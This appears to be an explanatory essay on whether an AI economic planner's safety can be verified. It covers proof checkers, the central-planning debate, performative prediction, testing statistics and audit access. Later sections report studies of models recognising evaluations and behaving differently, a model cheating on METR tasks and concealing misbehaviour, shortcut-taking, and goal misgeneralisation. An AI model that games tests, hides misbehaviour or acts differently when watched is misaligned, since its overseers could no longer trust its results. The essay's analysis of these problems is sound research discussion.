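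He also concludes that people can certify a system's safety permanently only if its behaviour has stopped changing. The cap on the bread tax is a counterexample. The neural network behind it can keep learning for years and set different taxes every day, but no tax on bread will exceed ten cents while the cap stays in place. Gumbau Mezquita in effect allows for this when he discusses safeguards. He says that his theorem can cease to apply to a system if the permitted changes are restricted, though the system then loses some of its ability to improve.

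A more flexible arrangement would let the planner rewrite everything except a small proof checker. The checker would install a new version only if it came with a proof that it obeyed the law. If the first version is lawful, every later one is too. Each check would delay an update, and the checker would reject good changes that nobody could prove lawful. For example, if a new version would predict fuel sales better but its proof was too long to find, the old version would stay in use.

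The planner might eventually propose a better checker as well. To approve it, the old checker would need a proof that whatever the new one accepts is true. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises a theorem by the logician Martin Löb as showing that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness. The old checker therefore could not approve a checker with the same or stronger rules of proof on these grounds. It might approve one with weaker rules, but after several such replacements the planner could prove very little. The remaining option is for people to decide when to replace the checker, which is easier if it is short enough for them to read.

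## Whether the planner's model fits the economy

A proof checker can confirm that the planner's guarantees follow from its world model, but not that the model fits the economy. Economists have argued for a century about whether any central authority could learn enough about an economy to describe it correctly.

### The debate over central planning

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the argument in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), where he claimed that a socialist state could not calculate rationally at all. If the state owns every factory, machine and raw material, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Suppose engineers can take a railway over a valley with a steel bridge, or around it with twice the labour. Without prices, they can't tell which route costs society less, because tonnes of steel and hours of work have no common measure.

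The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that the prices need not come from a market. A planning board could announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to treat it as given. The board would raise the price if managers ordered more steel than the mills produced, and lower it if steel piled up. By trial and error, the board would arrive at prices that balanced supply and demand.

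*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. Hayek wrote that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if someone had all the facts about people's wants and the available resources, but nobody does. A shipper knows which steamer is leaving half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change daily and are lost in official statistics, which have to combine things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the people who know these facts must make the decisions that depend on them.

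Those people learn from prices what they need to know about everyone else. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because either a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing which happened.

In the 1960s Lange returned to the subject and declared the problem solved. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes him as saying that a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second", which made the market look like a calculating device from before electronics. Computing speed is a good answer to the objection that the arithmetic would take too long, but it does not answer Hayek, who had already accepted that the arithmetic could be done and asked where the numbers would come from.

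Martinelli thinks that no AI could supply them. Much economic knowledge is tacit (people use it without being able to put it into words), and much of it matters only to the people in a particular situation. A planner might know Sarah's bank balance and that she needs a car for work, but not that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. Martinelli adds that entrepreneurs set themselves new goals, which he believes neither AI nor a public agency can do for them. This is a weak basis for calling planning impossible in principle, because the limit on AI could turn out to be temporary. His argument also applies only to plans that replace the market entirely.

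In Parson's preferred version, the planner does not replace the market. Buyers and sellers agree on a price first, so the shipper's and the foreman's knowledge still reaches others through prices. But the planner exists to correct for harm to third parties, and nobody trades that harm, so prices don't reflect it. How much a factory's smoke bothers the people next door depends on which way their bedrooms face and whether a child has asthma. Hayek's objection therefore still mostly applies to the work the market leaves to the planner.

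### When central control yields more

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models how AI might weaken that objection. Two local managers, say of cafés, work with a headquarters. Each party chooses how much effort to put in, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. They then divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party what it adds, on average, to the groups that could form. A manager who owns her café could leave and still run it, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to work hard.

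The comparison between central and local ownership depends on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. It is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when she and headquarters have both cafés to work with instead of one.
- α (alpha) is the manager's independence. It is the fraction of the value of her extra effort that remains if she runs her café without headquarters.

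Let v be the value of a little extra effort when the manager and headquarters run one café together. The Shapley value gives this partnership a weight of 1/6 and the manager working alone a weight of 1/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to run alone, and these two parts of her reward come to λv/6. If she owns her café, they come to v/6 + αv/2. The remaining part, for all three working together, is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ > 1 + 3α. It never weakens headquarters' incentive, so it yields more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, for instance, the condition holds when coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

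This changes if only the manager knows what her customers want and she cannot pass the knowledge on. A café is then worthless without its manager. If headquarters owns it, headquarters gains nothing and the manager loses her reason to make an effort, so local ownership yields more however large λ is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

AI can make the knowledge transferable. A system that learns from till receipts may predict a neighbourhood's taste in ice cream as well as the shopkeeper can, and one that learns from recordings of skilled workers may pick up habits the workers could never explain. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

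AI also raises the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 21 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of seven needs a λ above 3.66, while one that can keep track of all 21 needs one above 1.22.

As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose head office used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. These facts fit the model, but retailers can grow for many other reasons. Cookie chains and supermarkets also buy their flour at market prices, so their success is weak evidence that a planner could run the whole economy.

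The model also skips the hardest step, which is getting accurate knowledge to headquarters. It assumes the knowledge is accurate once it arrives and leaves out managers who hide what they know because they expect to lose their cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other reasons why control may stay local: AI may handle rare situations badly, distant controllers may react too late, and laws may require a person to decide. They expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

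### A planner and a market in simulation

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with markets in simulated economies, each with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. A table of coefficients records how much of each product goes into making every product, including itself. If making steel uses up a fifth of all steel, for example, delivering 100 tonnes to customers means producing 125.

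The planner receives a distorted signal of what people want, calculates the output needed from every sector, and prioritizes essential goods. In the first market, firms set their output based on expected profit, and prices adjust over ten rounds. A second market has smoother prices and a larger emergency supply. A separate program then scores each result on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution. It uses 25 sets of weights, and lower scores are better.

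| System | Average loss, first ten economies | Average loss, five further economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Market | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Market with larger emergency supply | 0.268 | 0.270 |

The planner won in every economy and under every set of weights. A program searched for disruptions that would make the planner lose to the stronger market and found none, though it tried only 18 steps per search. The planner also won in all 100 additional economies.

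Fernández Salguero nevertheless calls the question of which institution is better "unresolved", because the simulation favours the planner in ways that more runs cannot correct. It assigns the 140 firms to sectors at random and never lets a firm move or a new one start. This leaves an average of about 59 of the 150 sectors without a firm, and the economy he inspected had 61 such sectors. The planner, by contrast, can order production in every sector. It also receives the table of coefficients and an average of the regions' hidden local knowledge, so it has much of the information Hayek said a planner would lack. The program always sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, so the search for failures could not have detected any.

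The simulation therefore compares one planner with one badly equipped market, but it does show that the arithmetic is easy. Basic calculations for an economy of 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, as Lange had predicted.

The fixed coefficients are another weakness because they describe production methods that are already known. Samothrakis (2024) remarks in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* that planners working from 2023 tables would, at best, have a perfect 2023 economy in 2030.

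### Testing a model against the past

Fernández Salguero separates four things that people might mean by a successful test. His benchmark provides good evidence that the program solves its equations correctly and partial evidence that the comparison is fair within the simulation. It provides no evidence that the model matches observed economies or that its conclusions would survive real politics and people who try to cheat.

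He recommends testing whether a model matches an economy by fitting it only to data from before a real episode, such as a fuel crisis. The modellers would then predict the shortages, queues and prices, and compare their predictions with what happened. This is a much better test than checking the model against the data used to fit it. A model of the fuel market that leaves out smugglers would probably fail if smuggling was common during the crisis.

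But past data reflects the policies in force at the time. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued, in what became known as the Lucas critique, that the statistical patterns economists find in old data may disappear when a government acts on them, because people adjust to the new policy. In the 1960s, many economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and thought governments could lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. Once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s several countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

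The planner could make the same mistake with heat pumps. Suppose households normally buy 1,000 a month, but sales rose to 1,400 in the occasional months when the government subsidised them. A model fitted to this pattern would predict that a permanent subsidy raises sales by 40 percent. But in the month after each subsidy, sales fell to 650, because most of the extra buyers had only brought their purchase forward. Sales averaged 1,025 over the two months. Under a permanent subsidy nobody has a reason to hurry, so the lasting increase might be nearer 2.5 percent than 40.

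Lucas's remedy was to model the things a policy leaves unchanged, such as what people want and what technology can do, and to work out from these how people would respond to a new rule. This helps if the modellers have identified those things correctly. Governments have rarely changed prices across a whole market economy at once, as the planner would, so the planner's builders would have little direct evidence about which things stay the same.

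### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the planner pays half of a €6 ferry ticket as long as it expects at least 500 passengers a day. Each day, 600 people travel if the fare is €3, and 300 if it is €6. If the planner forecasts 300 passengers, it withdraws the subsidy, the fare rises to €6, and 300 people travel. If it forecasts 600, it keeps the subsidy and 600 people travel. Auditors who compared forecasts with passenger counts would find no error in either case.

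A planner that started with a mistaken forecast of 450 passengers would withdraw the subsidy, count 300, lower its forecast to match and be right every day afterwards. Its records would suggest that few islanders want the ferry, although twice as many would use it at the old fare.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that appear while it is in use, so that retraining on those data would not change it. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error when each possible model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. A stable model may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond only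 mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

The ferry's passengers respond sharply because the fare doubles at a threshold, and both forecasts are stable. Both are also optimal, since neither has any error. The choice between them therefore has to be based on welfare, by judging whether 300 extra journeys are worth the subsidy of €1,800 a day.

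Großmann describes a harmful case from predictive policing, which Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. When police go to a district more often, they record more crime there, and a program that learns from these records sends them back. The district can end up with ever more police even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

To break such a loop, someone has to act against the forecast occasionally. The planner could keep the subsidy on a random selection of ferries, regardless of its forecast, and count the passengers. This would produce evidence that ordinary operation cannot, though some islanders would pay double for the sake of the experiment.

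### Terra

The stablecoin TerraUSD, a digital token meant always to be worth one dollar, collapsed in May 2022 because its designers had made a false assumption about how people would behave. The system held no dollars to back the token, but its public rules let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a second token whose price could vary, or do the reverse.

If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents. The exchange also destroyed the TerraUSD, which reduced the supply and helped raise its price. But this worked only if somebody wanted to buy the new Luna. Redeeming a million TerraUSD created 12,500 Luna when Luna stood at $80, but would create ten million at ten cents. As holders rushed to redeem, the new Luna drove down Luna's price, so each further redemption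 created even more. The supply of Luna grew from about 350 million to more than six trillion within days, and the two tokens together lost roughly $40 billion in value.

A proof that the program created the right number of Luna for each redemption would have been correct throughout. But the system also relied on the false assumption that the market would always absorb the new Luna, and nothing in the code could make that true. Belief in Luna's value also depended on belief in TerraUSD, so confidence had supported the system much as the forecast of 600 passengers supports the ferry.

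The system's record was misleading too. TerraUSD slipped below a dollar in May 2021 and recovered, and the company behind it, Terraform Labs, credited the algorithm. Its co-founder Do Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025 and admitted concealing a trading firm's part in the recovery. Anyone who had used that episode to validate the model would have credited the algorithm with the effect of the trading firm's purchases.

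### Harm from systems that each behave well

The traders who left TerraUSD each acted sensibly, but their combined exits destroyed it. Großmann's third claim is that a group of AI systems may likewise cause harm even if every system meets its specification, because alignment "does not compose". Someone would have to establish alignment again for the group, and once more for the society in which the group operates.

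In a harmless example from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's software charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because the second seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one. Either rule makes sense against an ordinary competitor, but together they raised the prices by about 27 percent each round, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before someone intervened.

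Großmann cites several experiments with groups of AI models. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of several agents achieved business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed ethical principles less well, even though the models had been trained to follow them. In an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, agents with a shared goal began to pursue conflicting goals when they could talk in private, and the group did worse. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents spoke could substantially change what they decided.

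He concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways, and that none first established that the individual agents were aligned. The studies are therefore better evidence that current safety training does not reliably carry over to groups than that perfectly aligned agents would form a harmful group. His general statement is also too strong, because some properties do carry over. If every regional planner in a country follows a rule against taxing medicine, nobody in the country pays tax on medicine. Engineers can choose rules for the parts based on how the whole system should behave, as Melo and colleagues proposed for the components of a single program. This is much harder for goals such as stable prices, which depend on what everyone does at once.

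A single planner for the whole economy would not have to compete with other planners, but it would still have to deal with the software that firms use to set prices. If the planner taxes away part of any price that looks too high, each firm's software may learn to raise the price in small steps that the planner's model classifies as normal. Customers would then pay more every month, even though the firms broke no law and the planner applied its formula correctly.

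## How much testing and a clean record can show

Even a record with no failures supports a weaker claim about the planner than most people expect. A legislature that doubts the planner's model of the economy could test the planner. Engineers could run it on millions of recorded sales and count how often it charges the wrong tax, or the government could let it manage one region for a few years. People judge airlines and surgeons by their records in the same way, without understanding exactly how they work.

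### The rule of three

Suppose the planner gets each tax wrong with the same small probability p, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of n correct taxes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. If p were higher than 3/n, testers would see n correct taxes in a row less than one time in twenty. After n trials with no mistakes, statisticians therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 3/n, and call this the rule of three.

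Auditors who check the tax on 10,000 sales and find no mistakes can claim that the planner gets fewer than about 3 in 10,000 wrong. After three million clean tests, they can claim fewer than one in a million. But if the planner makes ten million decisions a day, that error rate still allows up to ten wrong taxes a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the auditors need thirty million clean tests, and they have to know the right tax for each one.

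Ten small overcharges a day may be acceptable if the victims can get their money back. A collapse of the whole economy is much worse, and testers have only one economy to observe. If each year counts as one trial, the government would need about 300 years without a collapse to show with 95 percent confidence that collapses happen less than once a century on average. After 20 years without one, it could rule out, with the same confidence, only rates higher than about one collapse every seven years.

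### A billion hours without a failure

Aircraft engineers have the same problem. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) asks whether anyone could show that software is that reliable.

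They started with what an observer believes about the failure rate and updated it with the test results. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system therefore has an even chance of running another billion hours without failure only if it has already run a billion, which is about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a century without a collapse gives the planner an even chance of another century, and a 95 percent chance of only about five more years.

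An observer with good reason to expect reliability needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons weak. If a company's ten previous systems all met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a probability of 11/12, or about 92 percent, of meeting it. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Combining the company's record with failure-free tests of the new system helps a little. But an observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of such tests that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failing must have more or less believed it before the tests began.

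Repairing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold after nearly twelve times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long clean run to be confident that it didn't. If the planner's engineers installed a new version every month, no version would have more than a month's record of its own.

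Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for validating such extreme reliability in systems that rely on complex software. They accepted that some systems achieve it, such as the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But nobody can know that a system is this reliable until people have used it for a very long time. Designers can avoid needing such reliability. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let engineers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other protection as well.

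Computers later became fast enough to run far more tests in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this but warned that confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the program that judges whether each result is correct. The planner could get through 300 simulated years in an afternoon without a collapse. If the simulated drivers never buy smuggled fuel, that record is weak evidence of how the planner would perform in a country where real drivers do.

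### Programs that fail together

If a government runs thirty regional planners for ten years to shorten the wait, their combined 300-year record may provide little more evidence than ten years of a single planner. The rule of three requires independent trials, but thirty copies of one program share every fault, and an oil shock would hit all thirty regions at once.

Separately written planners might share fewer faults. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Suppose each of three planners sets the wrong tax on one sale in 1,000. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on about three sales in a million. But if a tenth of each planner's errors fall on sales that all three get wrong, the majority will be wrong on about 100 sales in a million.

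Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

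The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 130 times. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees, not only when the angle is zero. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher is unlikely to explain them. Littlewood and Strigini's more general explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the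 others are more likely to fail on it too.

The experiment covered one problem, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and Strigini thought that extra versions help, though much less than they would if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that aircraft need.

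The idea is attractive again because language models write programs cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. But three planners written by the same model might share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### When conditions change

Tests measure how often the planner fails on a particular mix of sales. Suppose one sale in 1,000 is of medicine, and the planner sets the wrong tax on one in 1,000 medicine sales but makes no other mistakes. With ten million sales a day, it makes ten mistakes a day. If an epidemic raises medicine to one sale in ten, the same planner makes 1,000 mistakes a day.

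Machine learning researchers call such a change distribution shift. Littlewood and Strigini warned of a similar problem in ordinary software. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Firms could also cause a shift on purpose. If the planner mistakenly subsidises one very rare type of contract, three million random tests may never include it, but a firm that discovers the subsidy will sign as many of those contracts as it can. Testers can search for such loopholes, but if they find none, they cannot use the rule of three to work out how many remain, because they did not pick their cases at random and the firms may be better at searching.

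### Systems that recognise a test

Software can behave differently in a test than in use, whereas a bridge carries a test load the same way it carries traffic. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. AI models can often recognise a test even though nobody programmed them to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

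A clean record can be much less informative if the planner recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of its tests and makes no mistakes in those, but treats the rest like real sales. Three million clean tests then count as only 300,000. The upper limit on its failure rate in use rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, or up to 100 wrong taxes a day. If it recognises every test, the tests put no limit on its failures in use.

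*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models read records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether each record came from an evaluation. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

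These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. They also cite evidence from 2025 that models raise the subject themselves. In tests for scheming, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs. For a later model, Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

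A model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words.

### How recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, in openly available models, detecting a test was only weakly linked to behaving differently, although it examined only one model's behaviour in depth.

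In a November 2026 OpenAI study, six models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that the models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

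Hsu and Arnesen attribute the difference mainly to what the models thought the test was measuring. The models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test tasks only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample, but the study is a good reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer than it is.

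Another result from the same month points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that tempted models to take an improper shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions added that the test measured behaviour. The same addition lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on a single test, and peralice calls it very tentative.

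Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of being tested affects some of its models' choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's finding that evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of the audit records, up from 32 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

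More realistic tests help. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some of its tests on records of real work, but accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found that a test one generation of models mistakes for real use may look artificial to the next. The planner's testers might therefore have to build new tests for every version.

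### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Evaluators may not be able to agree on a score even when they have the test results. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits flaws in the test or breaks the task's rules. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

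| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

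Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves the task as intended, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it may be unable to do. Testers of the planner would have to decide how to score cheating before seeing the results. For example, if the planner met a pollution target by exploiting a fault in the sensors, the test should count as a failure even though the recorded pollution fell.

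### What evaluators say about their results

Evaluators are cautious about applying their results outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to larger systems and groups of agents. The planner would be a very large system and would deal with firms that use their own AI agents. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

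*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output contained so many references to being tested that the results were unreliable.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Tests can support that claim better than the broader claim that a model is safe.

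A cleaner record could even be a reason for concern. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported such behaviour. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that the usual testing before release cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

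## Finding out what objective the system pursues

Suppose the legislature tells the planner to raise household consumption, which the statistics office measures from till receipts. After five years, both actual consumption and the official figure have risen by 12 percent. The planner may be trying to raise actual consumption or the official figure. Every decision so far has served both aims equally well, so auditors cannot tell from its past decisions which one it pursues.

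The difference would appear if the planner considered a tax on seeds and garden tools. Households in one region eat vegetables worth €100 million a year, of which they grow €60 million worth and buy €40 million. With the tax, they would grow €20 million worth and buy €65 million. Their consumption would fall to €85 million, but the official figure, which counts only purchases, would rise from €40 million to €65 million. A planner that aims at consumption would reject the tax, and one that aims at the official figure would impose it.

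### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

Brcic and Yampolskiy class such cases as problems of indistinguishability. When two causes produce the same data, auditors cannot tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind. They need a different kind, which they might get by proposing the seed tax to the planner in a simulation. If the planner rejects the tax, they can rule out one wrong objective, but it might still value only food, or only regions with many voters. The auditors can test only the differences they think of, and the planner might recognise the simulation as a test.

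Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of behaviour may not be enough to identify the objective behind it. They studied how a machine might infer people's wants from their behaviour, which depends on both what they want and how well they act on it. They represent the wants as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and the way people act on them as a procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some procedure turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a procedure can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

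For example, if the planner taxes soot heavily wherever it finds any, at least three explanations fit:

- It aims to reduce soot and chooses its taxes well.
- It aims to increase soot and always chooses the worst way of doing so.
- It has no aim and follows a fixed list of rules, which includes taxing soot.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the system's objective, although most people would call the reduction of soot the simplest. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs, one to the aim and one to the procedure, turns a planner that is good at reducing soot into one that is bad at increasing it, so the two descriptions are about equally long. The list of rules is among the simplest explanations, because any explanation must contain enough information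 to reproduce the behaviour and the list contains hardly anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than these. Their results assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define.

This problem is less serious for the planner than it looks, because all three explanations predict the same taxes, and so the same good and harm, in every situation. Auditors also know that engineers trained the planner to do well at something, so they have good reason to dismiss the idea that it always fails at its aim. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people need assumptions of this kind and cannot get them from observation alone.

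Auditors see only some of the taxes and need to know the planner's objective to predict the rest. If they favor the simplest objective that fits the taxes they have seen, they may choose the wrong one, and training may favor the same wrong objective for the same reason. The planner already receives the official figure, so learning to raise that figure is probably easier than learning to raise what households consume.

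### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agents earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging obstacles competently. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

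Counting the coins an agent collects can fail to reveal this mistake. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so its score is weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

Langosco and colleagues saw the agent run past the coin but still could not be sure what its goal was. The goal might have been to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of each level, and they needed more experiments to conclude that it was to move right. They also found that the part of the system that chose actions and the part that predicted rewards had learned different goals, so a system may have no single objective for auditors to find.

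More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach them throughout the level. The planner's engineers could likewise train it on cases in which actual consumption and the official figure diverge. But they would have to know about those cases in advance and measure what households actually consumed, which the official statistics fail to do.

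### What auditors can see

How much auditors can learn about an objective depends on what the operator lets them examine. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe four kinds of access, which would work as follows for the planner:

| Access | What auditors can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Choose inputs and examine the outputs | Ask for a decision on the seed tax |
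| Some internal information (grey-box) | Also see, for instance, how probable each possible output was | Find that the planner almost imposed the tax |
| Full internals (white-box) | Also read and change the numbers inside the system, and retrain it | Look for signs that it treats recorded and unrecorded purchases differently |
| Training data and records (outside-the-box) | Study the data, code, design decisions and the developer's own test results | Discover that engineers rewarded it for raising the official figure |

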